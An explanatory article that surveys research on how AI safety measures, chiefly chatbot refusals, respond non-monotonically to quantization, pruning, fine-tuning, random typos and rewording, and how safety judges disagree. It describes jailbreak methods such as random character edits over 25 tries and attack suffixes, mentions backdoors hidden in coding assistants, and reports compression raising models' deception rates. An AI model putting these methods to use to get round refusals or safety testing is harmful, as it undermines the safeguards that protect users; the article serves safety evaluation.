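# Non-monotonic responses of AI safety measures to perturbations

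## What does a non-monotonic response look like?

Developers add safety measures to AI systems, such as training a chatbot to decline dangerous requests, and test those measures before release. Afterwards, an owner may shrink the system to fit on a laptop, a company may train it further on its own documents, or a user may make a typing error. Each of these is a perturbation, which is a change to a model, its input or its output that comes after someone built the safety measure. A safety measure responds non-monotonically when it performs better as the perturbation grows over one range and worse as it grows over another, whereas most people would expect a larger perturbation to do more damage.

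Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models consist of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the models produce useful text.

### Four safety measures and four kinds of change

The most familiar safety measure is refusal, as when a chatbot declines to tell a user how to build a bomb. Another is the watermark, a statistical pattern in generated text or images that lets a detector identify their source. A teacher could use the detector to check whether a particular chatbot wrote an essay.

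Backdoor removal deals with planted behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code until a certain phrase turns up in the request, and then insert a security hole. Removal usually means further training meant to erase the behaviour, but it can be less thorough than it looks. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which removal lowered the backdoor's success rate but left a weakness that a few poisoned training examples could reopen.

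A monitor is a separate classifier, or a probe reading the model's internal activity, that flags harmful inputs, outputs or intentions. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta, a language model trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Monitors are now part of commercial products. According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the two Anthropic models are the same underlying model, with classifiers added to Fable.

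One kind of perturbation is noise, which is random variation in an input (such as a grainy photograph sent to a chatbot) or inside the model itself. Another is rewording, which changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), a case study of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, warns that a model can look robust on a single prompt but prove fragile after a minimal rephrasing.

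Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, for example by storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization) or setting some of them to zero (pruning). *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes quantization as part of the default route for local models, so anyone who runs a chatbot on a home computer has probably used a quantized one. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, as when a hospital adapts a model to clinical conversations.

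A model's safety may degrade even without an attacker. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists quantization, noise in the weights or internal activity, and hardware faults among the generic changes that may be enough to degrade it.

### Strength, curves and the strongest test

Perturbation strength measures how large the change is. For noise it might be the standard deviation, for pruning the share of weights removed, and for fine-tuning the number of training steps. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) altered random characters in harmful prompts and set the strength as a proportion of the prompt's length. At a proportion of 0.1, a 200-character prompt has 20 altered characters. They tied strength to length because a fixed number of edits could garble a short prompt but barely change a long one.

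Plotting the performance of a safety measure against strength gives its response curve. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, wrote one down as

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

where θ stands for the model's original weights, d for a random direction scaled to the size of those weights, α for how far the experimenter moves along it, and S for a safety score, in their case the share of 80 harmful requests that the model did not refuse. In four open models safety stayed level for small α and then collapsed almost like a step. General ability declined gradually instead.

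A monotonic curve, followed outwards from the original model, never changes direction, though it may stay flat for a while or drop sharply. A monotonic change can also be an improvement. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) added steering vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that push it towards refusing, at increasing strengths. Refusals of harmful prompts rose, and so did refusals of harmless ones. A non-monotonic curve has at least one reversal, a point where it changes direction.

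A tester has a practical reason to care about the difference. Take three invented models and count the harmful answers each gives to 100 harmful requests as pruning removes more of its weights:

| Weights removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only rises | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Harm peaks in the middle | 2 | 11 | 24 | 13 | 5 |
| Harm dips, then rises | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 14 |

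Suppose the tester accepts up to 15 harmful answers and can run only one test. If harm h(s) never decreases as pruning strength s rises, it makes sense to test at 40%. The result is 14, which passes, so under this assumption every lighter pruning must pass too. This is the bracketing inference, in which h(s) cannot exceed h(40%) for any s up to 40%. With tests at two strengths, harm at any strength between them must lie between the two results.

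For the model whose harm peaks in the middle, the same test at 40% finds 5 harmful answers. This makes it look like the safest model in the table at that strength, but a customer who removes 20% of the weights gets 24 harmful answers. For the model whose harm dips and then rises, harm is highest at the strongest pruning tested, so that test still covers the weaker ones. But a tester who stops at 20% sees harm falling and may conclude that pruning improves safety.

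The tester does not know in advance which row of the table describes the model. Without independent reason to believe that harm only rises with strength, a test at the greatest strength shows the result only at that strength.

### Reversals, surprises and splits between models

Research on perturbations contains several kinds of unexpected result, but only a curve that reverses as strength grows is strictly non-monotonic. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) found that moderate pruning raised a model's refusals, while heavier pruning pushed them below the unpruned model's level. Vega and colleagues report a more dangerous kind of reversal, in which lighter random edits got past a defence that withstood heavier ones. Showing a reversal requires measurements at three or more strengths, counting zero, because two points can't show a change in direction.

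A single perturbation can also move a safety measure in an unexpected direction. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of over-refusal (declining harmless requests) in models that read images, added noise to the background of its images. GPT-4.1's refusal rate rose from 0.70 to 0.82, although one might expect noise to lower it. Because the test measures over-refusal, the extra refusals are not a gain in safety. The paper suggests that training on noisy data may have made the model oversensitive. It compares results only with and without noise, so more noise might raise refusals further or bring them back down.

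Other perturbations help some models and harm others. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) applied the quantization method AWQ to two sizes of the model Qwen3. The share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled fell from 14.67% to 11.00% in the version with 4 billion weights, but rose from 56.67% to 60.22% in the version with 1.7 billion. Both changes are small enough to be chance in samples of 300 and 450 requests, so they illustrate a split more than they prove one.

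Kadadekar provides stronger evidence. He compared measures of text quality with measures of safety across six models and a range of compressed formats. For all 36 pairs of measures, quality and safety rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. One of the formats, AWQ, lowered the refusal rate by 62 percentage points in a small Llama model and by 16 in a Mistral model.

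The order of results in a table can make a split or a surprise look like a reversal. For the larger Qwen3 model, Agnihotri and colleagues list harmful fulfilment of 14.67% at full precision, 13.33% with 8-bit storage, 11.00% with AWQ and 19.00% with plain 4-bit storage. Harm falls and then jumps across the table, but the four settings do not lie along one scale of strength. AWQ ordinarily stores four bits per weight too, and differs from the plain 4-bit format in method.

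Earlier work on quantization also mixes these patterns. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the findings mixed. One study it reviews suggests that moderate quantization may improve resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to get round refusals) while excessive quantization increases vulnerability, which would be a reversal. Another reports that quantization makes models more resistant to attacks carried over from other models but less resistant to direct ones, which is a split between attacks. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken or unintentionally strengthen a model's tendency to refuse.

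The distinction matters because each pattern invalidates a different inference. A reversal means a result at one strength does not carry over to another. A surprise means the tester may have misjudged the direction of harm and so picked the wrong condition as the worst case. A split means a result on one model does not predict the result on another.

### Who decides what counts as safe

Every number so far depends on how somebody labelled the model's answers. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that obtain a harmful answer, and it means little unless it is reported with the attack and the labelling method. It also depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Concerns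 in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

Over-refusal should be reported alongside both figures, because a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate but is useless. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 defines over-refusal as "refusing to respond to benign prompts". Its card for the later Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

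Refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts can move together by a lot. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), an unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and one form of retraining, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. A tester who measured only over-refusal would see a large improvement and miss the drop in refusals of unsafe prompts.

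The judge is the person, rule or model that labels each answer as refusal, compliance or harm. The simplest judges look for phrases such as "I cannot" and count any answer without one as a successful attack. They can fail over small details, as when the phrase-matcher in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* at first missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe. Other judges are trained classifiers or language models given written instructions.

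Judges disagree widely. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran eight judges over identical answers from a Llama 3 model and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, where a human annotator found 5.0%. The judge with the highest figure had counted dozens of refusals as successes, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. For attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.0% with phrase-matching and 2.7% with a language model that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the "successes" just translated the request back into English. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) had already criticised evaluators for treating every non-refusal as a success.

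*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four language-model judges with human labels on answers produced under attack and found the judges only slightly more accurate than chance. Their accuracy in ordinary use is probably higher, because the human labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, and these are harder to judge than the full set.

Whether a response appears non-monotonic can depend on the score used. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) varied the strength of a training-time defence and evaluated the same models with two scores. On a keyword-based harm score, the best setting was 2.0 and results were slightly worse at 4.0. On a content-moderation score, the best setting was 4.0, with no reversal.

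Gibberish causes the worst confusion, because a model that can no longer write coherently seldom gives useful harmful instructions. *ReasonAny* (2026) reports the clearest case. It used several methods to merge the weights of a safety-trained model with those of a reasoning model. One merged model answered only 0.53% of school mathematics problems correctly, but its attack success rate was zero, better than the 0.08 of its safety-trained parent. The merged model had collapsed into incoherent text, which the judge, a classifier for harmful content, did not flag.

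Other judges classify the same kind of failure differently. The classifier in *RefusalBench* (2026) counts an empty response as a refusal, so a model that returned nothing would be scored as refusing every prompt. Peng and colleagues noticed that their phrase-matcher counted refusals from a base model, which had no safety training, when it was only repeating its instructions. After Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the monitor Granite Guardian on harmless data, its refusal rate on 20 harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%. None of its outputs gave harmful help either, so its attack success rate alone would have looked excellent.

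Gibberish can also be scored as harmful. When Agnihotri and colleagues stored the smaller Qwen3 model in plain 4-bit form, the share of its answers that were repetitive and incoherent rose from about 3% to 42%, and the share scored as fulfilling harmful requests rose from 57% to 78%. One answer to a request for an insult kept repeating the word "insinuating".

Milder damage has the same effect. *DiffuGuard* (2025) found that making a family of language models generate text more randomly lowered both attack success and text quality. So at 40% pruning, the invented model whose harm peaks at 24 and falls back to 5 might have recovered its refusals, or it might no longer be able to write a sentence. The tester has to count the coherent answers to tell which happened.

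## Does compressing a model weaken its refusals?

Mild compression usually changes a model's refusals very little, and severe compression often weakens them. The effect of moderate compression depends on the model, the compression method and how researchers count refusals. Two studies from 2024 found that safety improved at first as compression increased, then got worse. The largest losses in recent work come from 4-bit formats that many people download ready-made, though the software used to run the models probably caused part of those losses.

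### How rounding works

A language model usually stores each weight in 16 bits. Quantization replaces these precise numbers with a small set of evenly spaced ones. The software takes a block of weights, finds the largest and chooses a step size s that lets the whole block fit into the available integers. It then divides every weight by s and rounds:

q = round(w / s) and ŵ = s × q

Here w is the original weight, q is the integer stored in the file, and ŵ is the value the model uses when it runs.

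For example, a block might have the weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04. Four bits are enough for the integers from −7 to 7, so the step s is 0.10 and the block becomes 0.1, −0.7, 0.3 and 0. Two bits allow only −1, 0 and 1, so s is 0.70 and the block becomes 0, −0.7, 0 and 0. Rounding to two bits sets three of the four weights to zero, much as pruning would. The largest weight sets the step for the whole block, so one unusually large weight can make the smaller ones round to zero.

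GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp and Ollama, two programs that run models on home computers. Its "k-quant" variants round weights in blocks and keep more bits for some parts of the model than for others. The file also stores the step sizes used for rounding, so a nominal 4-bit file holds more than four bits per weight. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which comes from Kadadekar's own research project, reports 4.85 bits per weight for Q4_K_M and 2.5 for Q2_K.

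AWQ and GPTQ both use sample text to decide how to round. AWQ runs the text through the model, notes which channels carry the most activity and scales the weights on those channels so that rounding harms them less. GPTQ rounds the weights one after another and, after each, adjusts those still to come so that they cancel the error. Its aim is to minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W stands for a layer's original weights, Ŵ for the rounded ones and X for the layer's input on the sample text. Both methods usually end up at about four bits per weight.

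Neither method is designed to preserve refusals. Weights that matter only for harmful requests, such as one for a bomb recipe, may have almost no effect on ordinary sample text, so errors in them barely change the formula's result. Banterhearts offers this as a hypothesis and has not tested it directly. The choice of sample text does seem to matter. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that safety declined even when the sample text was harmless, and that it could fall sharply when the text contained harmful examples. In those experiments, every quantization method lowered safety, and using fewer bits lowered it more.

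### A peak at 20 percent

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that compression might not have a simple effect on safety. Moderate quantization improved the models' scores for ethics and fairness, while quantization to 3 bits damaged them. These scores measure moral judgement and the treatment of different groups, so they are weak evidence of how a model responds to a dangerous request. In the same year, Vega and colleagues tested harmful prompts with random edits and found a more ordinary pattern. Storing weights and activations in 8 bits preserved safety, whereas storing weights in 4 bits tended to reduce it, by 10.5% in Llama 3.

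The reversal that Hasan and colleagues found under pruning concerns refusals themselves. They took three models with 7 billion weights each (Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2) and pruned them with a method called WANDA. WANDA gives every weight an importance score,

S = |W| × ‖X‖

which multiplies the size of the weight by the size of the input that reaches it. It then deletes the lowest-scoring share of the connections into each unit. The researchers deleted 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers, which control how much each word draws on the words before it. They did no retraining afterwards.

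The researchers wrote 225 harmful tasks in five categories, including cybercrime and hate speech, and put each task into ten jailbreak templates, making 2,250 prompts. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 sorted the answers into refusals, incomplete attempts and successful attempts, and the last two both counted as jailbreaks. It made no errors on 59 examples that the researchers had labelled by hand.

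Llama 2 Chat refused more as pruning rose to 20%, with an average gain of 8.5% across the five categories. At 30% pruning, it refused less than the unpruned model. Vicuna gained less, and Mistral, the least safe of the three before pruning, barely changed.

The pruned model could still write coherently, so gibberish does not explain the result. Llama 2's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell only from 48.3% to 47.5% at 20% pruning and to 47.0% at 30%. Its score on school mathematics fell more, from 19.7% to 15.5% at the heaviest pruning.

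The researchers attribute the gain to regularization, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. On this account, the deleted weights contributed little to ordinary language, and without them the model responds less to strange constructions such as jailbreak templates. The researchers measured the share of attention that went from the words of the harmful task to one another instead of to the template around them. This share peaked at 20% pruning, as refusals did. The pruned model also assigned the templates a lower probability than the original model did, although both assigned the bare request the same probability.

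The attention result is the best evidence for this explanation because it reproduces the peak. But it is a correlation in one model across four settings and doesn't show that the attention pattern caused the refusals. The paper's other argument, based on simple regression models, is weaker. When the researchers pruned 30% of the coefficients, prediction error fell slightly (from 1.48 to 1.45 in one case) if the inputs were closely correlated and there was little noise. In a noisier version of that case, the error rose. They tried only one level of pruning in these models, so the regressions cannot explain why a benefit at 20% would become a harm at 30%.

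An owner using pruning as a safety measure would have little room for error. Pruning only the attention layers worked better than pruning the whole model. In a ten-prompt test with an automated attack, the best pruning level was 30% rather than 20%.

### When quality holds and refusals fall

People who compress a model normally check that it still writes well. In June 2026, Kadadekar asked whether that check could replace a safety test. He tested 51 combinations of format and model, using six models with up to 7.6 billion weights. The formats were GGUF, at levels from 16 bits down to Q2_K, and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. Each combination answered 735 prompts that measured quality and 468 that measured safety. Of the safety prompts, 100 were direct harmful requests, 120 came from a jailbreak test, and the rest covered truthfulness and social bias.

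He called a combination a "hidden danger" if its quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the baseline, or improved, while refusals fell by at least 10 points. Nine combinations met this definition. A tenth came close, but its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points. Refusals fell by 11 to 68 points across these ten combinations. Seven of the ten were AWQ or GPTQ versions.

In the worst case, Llama 3.2 1B in GPTQ format, the refusal rate fell from 93.6% to 25.5%, while BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, rose by 8.5 points. Someone who looked only at BERTScore would have thought that compression had improved the model.

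No simple correction to the quality score would help, because its relationship to safety differed in direction between models. Banterhearts reports a correlation between BERTScore and refusals of +0.94 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where both collapsed, and −0.69 in phi-2, where refusals tended to fall as quality rose. Each correlation is based on only seven or eight formats, so the exact values mean little, but a rule that works for the Qwen model would mislead a tester about phi-2. Averaging over all six models would hide this difference.

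The refusal losses of 11 to 68 points come from a program that looks for about 15 stock phrases. Kadadekar also had a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judge the answers, and it found smaller losses overall. In the three of the ten combinations that are GGUF files, refusals fell by 3.6, 3.7 and 8.4 points by the judge's count, according to the tables in Banterhearts. All three drops are below the 10-point threshold. The five AWQ and GPTQ combinations on the smaller models lost between 22 and 44 points by the same count, which is less than phrase matching suggested but still a serious loss.

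So the warning about AWQ and GPTQ holds under both phrase-matching and model judges, but the warning about GGUF mostly does not. Kadadekar reports that a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first, Gemma, on 89.9% of 11,470 answers and changed none of the ten classifications. This makes an error specific to Gemma less likely, but it does not resolve the difference between model judges and phrase-matching, which the GGUF cases depend on.

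The judge found that Llama 3.2 3B refused 100% of harmful prompts at 16 bits and at three levels of compression. Phrase-matching found refusals on 76.4% of the prompts at 16 bits, 66.4% at Q4_K_M, 95.0% at Q3_K_S and 92.7% at Q2_K, so moderate compression appeared to weaken refusals and heavier compression appeared to strengthen them beyond the original. This apparent reversal reflected changes in the model's wording rather than in how often it refused. Banterhearts suggests that garbled text at the lowest levels happened to match the refusal phrases.

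In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), the two methods differed by more than 20 points in 23 of the 51 combinations. For Mistral 7B the gap was at least 64 points at every GGUF level, because the model declines politely in words that the program does not recognise.

### Four bits can mean very different things

Bits per weight is not a good measure of perturbation strength, because formats with similar bits per weight do different amounts of damage in Kadadekar's results. The table arranges those results by the sizes that Banterhearts lists. Its last column gives the largest change in refusals, up or down, that the judge found in any model.

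| Format | Bits per weight | Models tested | Hidden or near-hidden dangers | Largest judged change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8.0 | 4 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6.5 | 6 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.5 | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.85 | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| AWQ | about 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | about 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.36 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.5 | 6 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 16.36 |

People describe Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all as "4-bit", but no model's judged refusal rate changed by more than 2.73 points under Q4_K_M, while the largest changes under AWQ and GPTQ exceeded 50. The 2.73-point change was an increase and matches phi-2, whose judged refusal rate rose from 70.0% to 72.7%. The largest change under Q3_K_S, 8.18 points, matches a further rise in the same model. The project's figures are not fully consistent, since its model-by-model table puts the largest judged losses at 37 points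 for AWQ and 44 for GPTQ, but these are still far larger than the change under Q4_K_M.

Refusals in the table are stable down to 4.85 bits, collapse at 4 and largely recover at 3.5. These results do not form a single trend because the formats, like the Qwen3 formats discussed earlier, do not lie along one scale of strength. Within the GGUF files alone, the judged changes stay small until the lowest levels.

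### The software matters too

The comparison also fails to separate the effect of rounding from the effect of software for most of the AWQ and GPTQ losses. Kadadekar ran the AWQ and GPTQ versions on Transformers, a software library from Hugging Face, but measured most of their losses against an uncompressed model running on Ollama, which he also used for the GGUF files.

His own project had already found that refusal rates depend on the software running the model. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) gave the same prompts to three models on Ollama and on two server programs, vLLM and TGI. Compressed versions of Llama 3.2 1B on Ollama refused 88% to 95% of the direct harmful requests, while the uncompressed model on the servers refused only 54%. For jailbreak prompts, the compressed versions refused at least 92.5% and the uncompressed model 50%. Their scores on knowledge tests differed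 by only 4 points.

Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) estimates that the software running a model changes its overall safety score by 4 to 25 points, depending on the model. The report attributes this to the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks where the user's message starts and ends. GGUF files include their own template, while the server programs take one from Hugging Face's files. A model that learned to refuse a request under one format may not refuse it under another. The report treats this explanation as supported but unproven, because the weight format changed along with the program.

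If uncompressed Llama 3.2 1B refuses 54 of 100 direct requests and 60 of 120 jailbreak prompts in Hugging Face Transformers, its baseline there is roughly 52%, not 93.6%. The AWQ version refused 31.8% and the GPTQ version 25.5%, so rounding would account for losses of about 20 and 26 points instead of 62 and 68. This estimate assumes that Transformers behaves like the two servers, which nobody in the project checked.

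The AWQ and GPTQ versions of this model also scored 8 points higher on BERTScore, which is strange because rounding removes information. A change of format would explain the simultaneous jump in quality and drop in refusals more easily than the suggestion in Banterhearts that a model which has stopped refusing writes longer and more fluent answers. The quality score came from ordinary tasks such as summarising and coding, where there was little to refuse. Phi-2's answers to harmful requests also began differently. Before compression the most common opening was an apology, and in the GPTQ version it was "answer 1 research and identify", which reads like a reply to a worksheet.

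The software probably can't explain the whole drop in refusals. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it changed the overall safety score by only 3 to 7 points, while refusals fell by 25 points under AWQ and 48 under GPTQ. That model's quality also collapsed, as one would expect if rounding had damaged it. The missing control is to run the uncompressed models on the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ versions and count refusals again.

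### A screen based on how refusals begin

Kadadekar noticed that endangered models refuse differently as well as less often. A healthy model tends to open its refusals with one stock phrase. In the models that lost refusals, the openings varied more and the refusals grew longer. He turned this into a score called the Refusal Template Stability Index:

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ term measures the change in one feature of the refusals after compression, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The four features are the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share with a unique opening, the overall variety of openings and the average length. Each weight w reflects how closely its feature tracked the loss of refusals in the study.

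With a cutoff of 0.10, the score rated 23 of the 45 compressed combinations as low risk and flagged all ten dangerous ones for full safety testing. The result held when he left out one combination at a time and recalculated the weights. The share of unique openings alone flagged nine of the ten.

There are good reasons not to rely on the screen elsewhere. Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff on the same data he used to evaluate them, and he says other software would need a new calibration. With only ten dangerous cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. The screen also marked every AWQ and GPTQ combination as at least moderately risky, so it might partly be detecting the change of software. It also saves less work than it seems to, because a tester has to send the model harmful prompts and collect its refusals to calculate it, and by then could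 have a judge read the answers.

Looking inside the models was less useful. Earlier researchers had found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates requests it refuses from those it answers. This direction hardly moved in any of the compressed models, including those whose refusals collapsed (its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97). Neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was true of both safe and dangerous combinations, so it did not distinguish them.

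### A study that found little harm

In the same month, Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a much less alarming conclusion in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ, using six temperatures from 0 to 1 at each precision. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 answers from 161 configurations, or about 2,000 answers per configuration.

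For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit version had the same attack success rate as the original or a lower one. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with. Its attack success rate nearly doubled, from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Changing the temperature often had little effect on the average attack success rate, but it made the decision to refuse unstable in vulnerable models. The researchers' measure of instability reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1. A model may therefore decline a request and then answer it on the second try, and a test that takes one answer per prompt would miss much of this instability.

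Quantization and temperature together mostly did less damage than their separate effects would suggest. Prasad and Pal calculated an index that is negative when the combined damage is smaller than expected, and it ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. This is reassuring for anyone who has tested the two changes separately, at least within this range of settings.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies included 4-bit AWQ, so the choice of format cannot be the whole explanation. They also tested different models, and Kadadekar's sample leans towards very small ones. Prasad and Pal conclude that 4-bit storage can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. Llama 3.2 1B, which suffered the largest collapse, fits their pattern quite well if its baseline refusal rate on the relevant software was really about 52%, because it was then weakly protected in that setting. The 93.6% refusal rate on harmful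 prompts measured before compression would instead make it look like a counterexample.

The baselines also differ in their risk of a hidden change of format. The three precisions that Prasad and Pal compared can all run on the same software with the same chat template, which reduces that risk. Kadadekar's design did not allow this in most of the comparisons that produced his largest losses.

The results also differ because the studies use different measures and judges. Kadadekar's main measure counts refusals, while Prasad and Pal's counts harmful answers, so a model that stops refusing but gives no useful harmful help looks bad only in Kadadekar's study. Kadadekar's phrase-matcher exaggerates the difference because it misses refusals that use phrases not on its list. For phi-2 in GPTQ format, the phrase-matcher gave a refusal rate of 3.2%, compared with 41.9% from the judge.

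Finally, the prompts differ in number and probably in difficulty. Banterhearts estimates that 220 refusal prompts per combination are enough to reliably detect only changes of about 18 points or more. The largest losses are far above that threshold, but the AWQ and GPTQ losses on Mistral 7B, at 12 and 16 points, are below it.

The software difference is probably the most important of these and the easiest to check. For now, the result showing the smaller change seems the better guide to 4-bit AWQ on a model with strong safety training. Under either reading, Kadadekar's practical advice not to skip the safety test because of a good quality score still holds. Someone who tests the exact file on the exact software that users will run can find a loss in safety without knowing whether rounding or formatting caused it.

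Other results from 2026 also suggest that mild quantization does little harm. Banterhearts compared Q4_K_M with Q8_0, using the same software (Ollama) for both, and found only a trivial difference in safety in all three models. In Banterhearts' summary of the whole project, every model kept at least 93% of its original safety score at Q4_K_M.

However, stable refusals do not guarantee that other safeguards are intact. Agnihotri and colleagues tested both refusals and deception and found that deception was more sensitive to compression. Plain 4-bit storage significantly raised the deception rate. Performance on refusals, deception and instruction-following degraded independently, and AWQ seemed to hurt instruction-following more than plain 4-bit storage did.

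### Quantizing the key-value cache

Besides its weights, a running model stores many temporary numbers. For each word of a conversation, it computes a "key" and a "value", which it uses when processing later words. It keeps these in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. The cache grows with the conversation, so operators often quantize it to save memory. This leaves the weights unchanged, so a safety test of the downloaded file would not reveal the cache quantization.

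Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou measured the effect in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), using 1,894 prompts on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%, so a quality check would again have missed the problem. The number of bits at which refusals collapsed differed by up to four between model families, and the researchers found no setting that was safe for all of them.

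The number of bits was a poor measure of strength here as well. One common 8-bit format, fp8_e5m2, uses five bits for the scale of a number and two for its finer digits, so between 1 and 2 it can represent only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this format flipped 30.3% of decisions, on a measure Xu and colleagues call the conditional flip. That was about 150 times as many as in a simulation of 8-bit storage with evenly spaced values.

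They sort the failures into three types. In "outlier-crushes-safety", an unusually large value stretches the step size until rounding erases the smaller values that support refusal, as happened to the small weights in the 2-bit example. In "outlier-as-safety", the large value seems to carry the refusal, so the damage comes from distorting it. In "multi-layer dilution", the loss is spread over many layers, with no single place to repair.

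The types need different repairs. Protecting the outliers should help when refusal depends on them, but may do nothing for damage spread across the model. Xu and colleagues built a 20-prompt diagnostic that assigns a model to one of the types and then gives more bits to the layers that need them. Its predictions held for models and prompts not used to develop it. The full procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time and, in the best case, recovered 97% of the lost safety, using at most 7% more memory.

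## Do typos, random characters and rewording help or hurt refusals?

Typos, random characters and rewording can both help and hurt refusals. Adding random characters to a request sometimes gets a model to answer when it would otherwise refuse, especially if someone can try many times. Random characters also break attacks that depend on an exact string of text. Rewording makes refusals more likely in some cases and less likely in others, and the largest shifts come from edits that change what the model has to do as well as how the request sounds.

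### Twenty-five tries with random typos

Vega and colleagues tested 17 models on 25 randomly altered copies of each of 450 harmful prompts, which covered 45 kinds of harm. Some copies had a random string added at the start, middle or end. Others had single characters replaced, inserted or deleted throughout the text. Each alteration amounted to 5% of the prompt's length.

The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next word, so an unaltered prompt would get the same answer all 25 times. An attack succeeded if enough of the 25 answers complied. One compliant answer was not always enough, because the automatic judge had 25 chances to make a mistake. The researchers used 1,220 hand-labelled cases to set a threshold for each kind of change. For replaced characters, they required at least three compliant answers, which cut the estimated rate of false successes from 19.7%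 to 4.9%.

Random changes raised attack success by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points in the safety-trained models. Deleting characters raised it from 23.6% to 40.0% in Llama 3 8B and from 34.9% to 44.2% in GPT-4o. Scattered changes raised it more than added strings did, in some models by a factor of two or more. Vega and colleagues suspect this is because models read text in chunks called tokens. A typo inside a word changes its tokens, so the request may stay understandable while looking unlike anything in the safety training. An added string leaves the request's tokens mostly intact.

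Altering 7.5% or 10% of the characters tended to increase the gains in attack success from scattered changes, but made little difference to the gains from added strings. The trend in attack success did not reverse within that range.

### One try or many

These figures describe a persistent user. For someone who asks once, the effect of a typo can be the opposite. Suppose a model answers 5 of 100 harmful requests, always the same five. Now suppose that after a random change it answers each of the 100 with a probability of 2%. On an average try, harmful answers fall from 5 to 2. But the chance of at least one answer in 25 independent tries is

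1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40

so a user who tries each request 25 times gets answers to about 40 of them. The same noise has strengthened refusals on one measure and weakened them on the other.

### A defence that works better against longer suffixes

Something similar happened with a version of Zephyr 7B that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on attacks until it refused them. The attacks were nonsense suffixes, always 20 tokens long, that an automated search had found. Vega and colleagues tested the model with random suffixes of ten lengths, from 5 to 50 characters. About 25 random characters make 22 tokens, close to the length used in training.

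The table gives results for the trained model, worked out from the study's figures for the original Zephyr and the differences that training made.

| Suffix length (characters) | Harmful requests answered at least once in 25 tries | Harmful requests answered on an average try | Harmless requests answered on an average try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% | 62.0% | not reported |
| 5 | 70.5% | 33.0% | 81.5% |
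| 10 | 56.0% | 16.3% | 68.7% |
| 25 | 25.5% | 4.6% | 44.7% |
| 50 | 19.8% | 3.2% | 41.2% |

For a user with 25 tries, a five-character suffix works better than none, but longer suffixes work much worse. This reversal with suffix length was found in one model with one judge. It does not appear on an average try, where every increase in length in the table lowers the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

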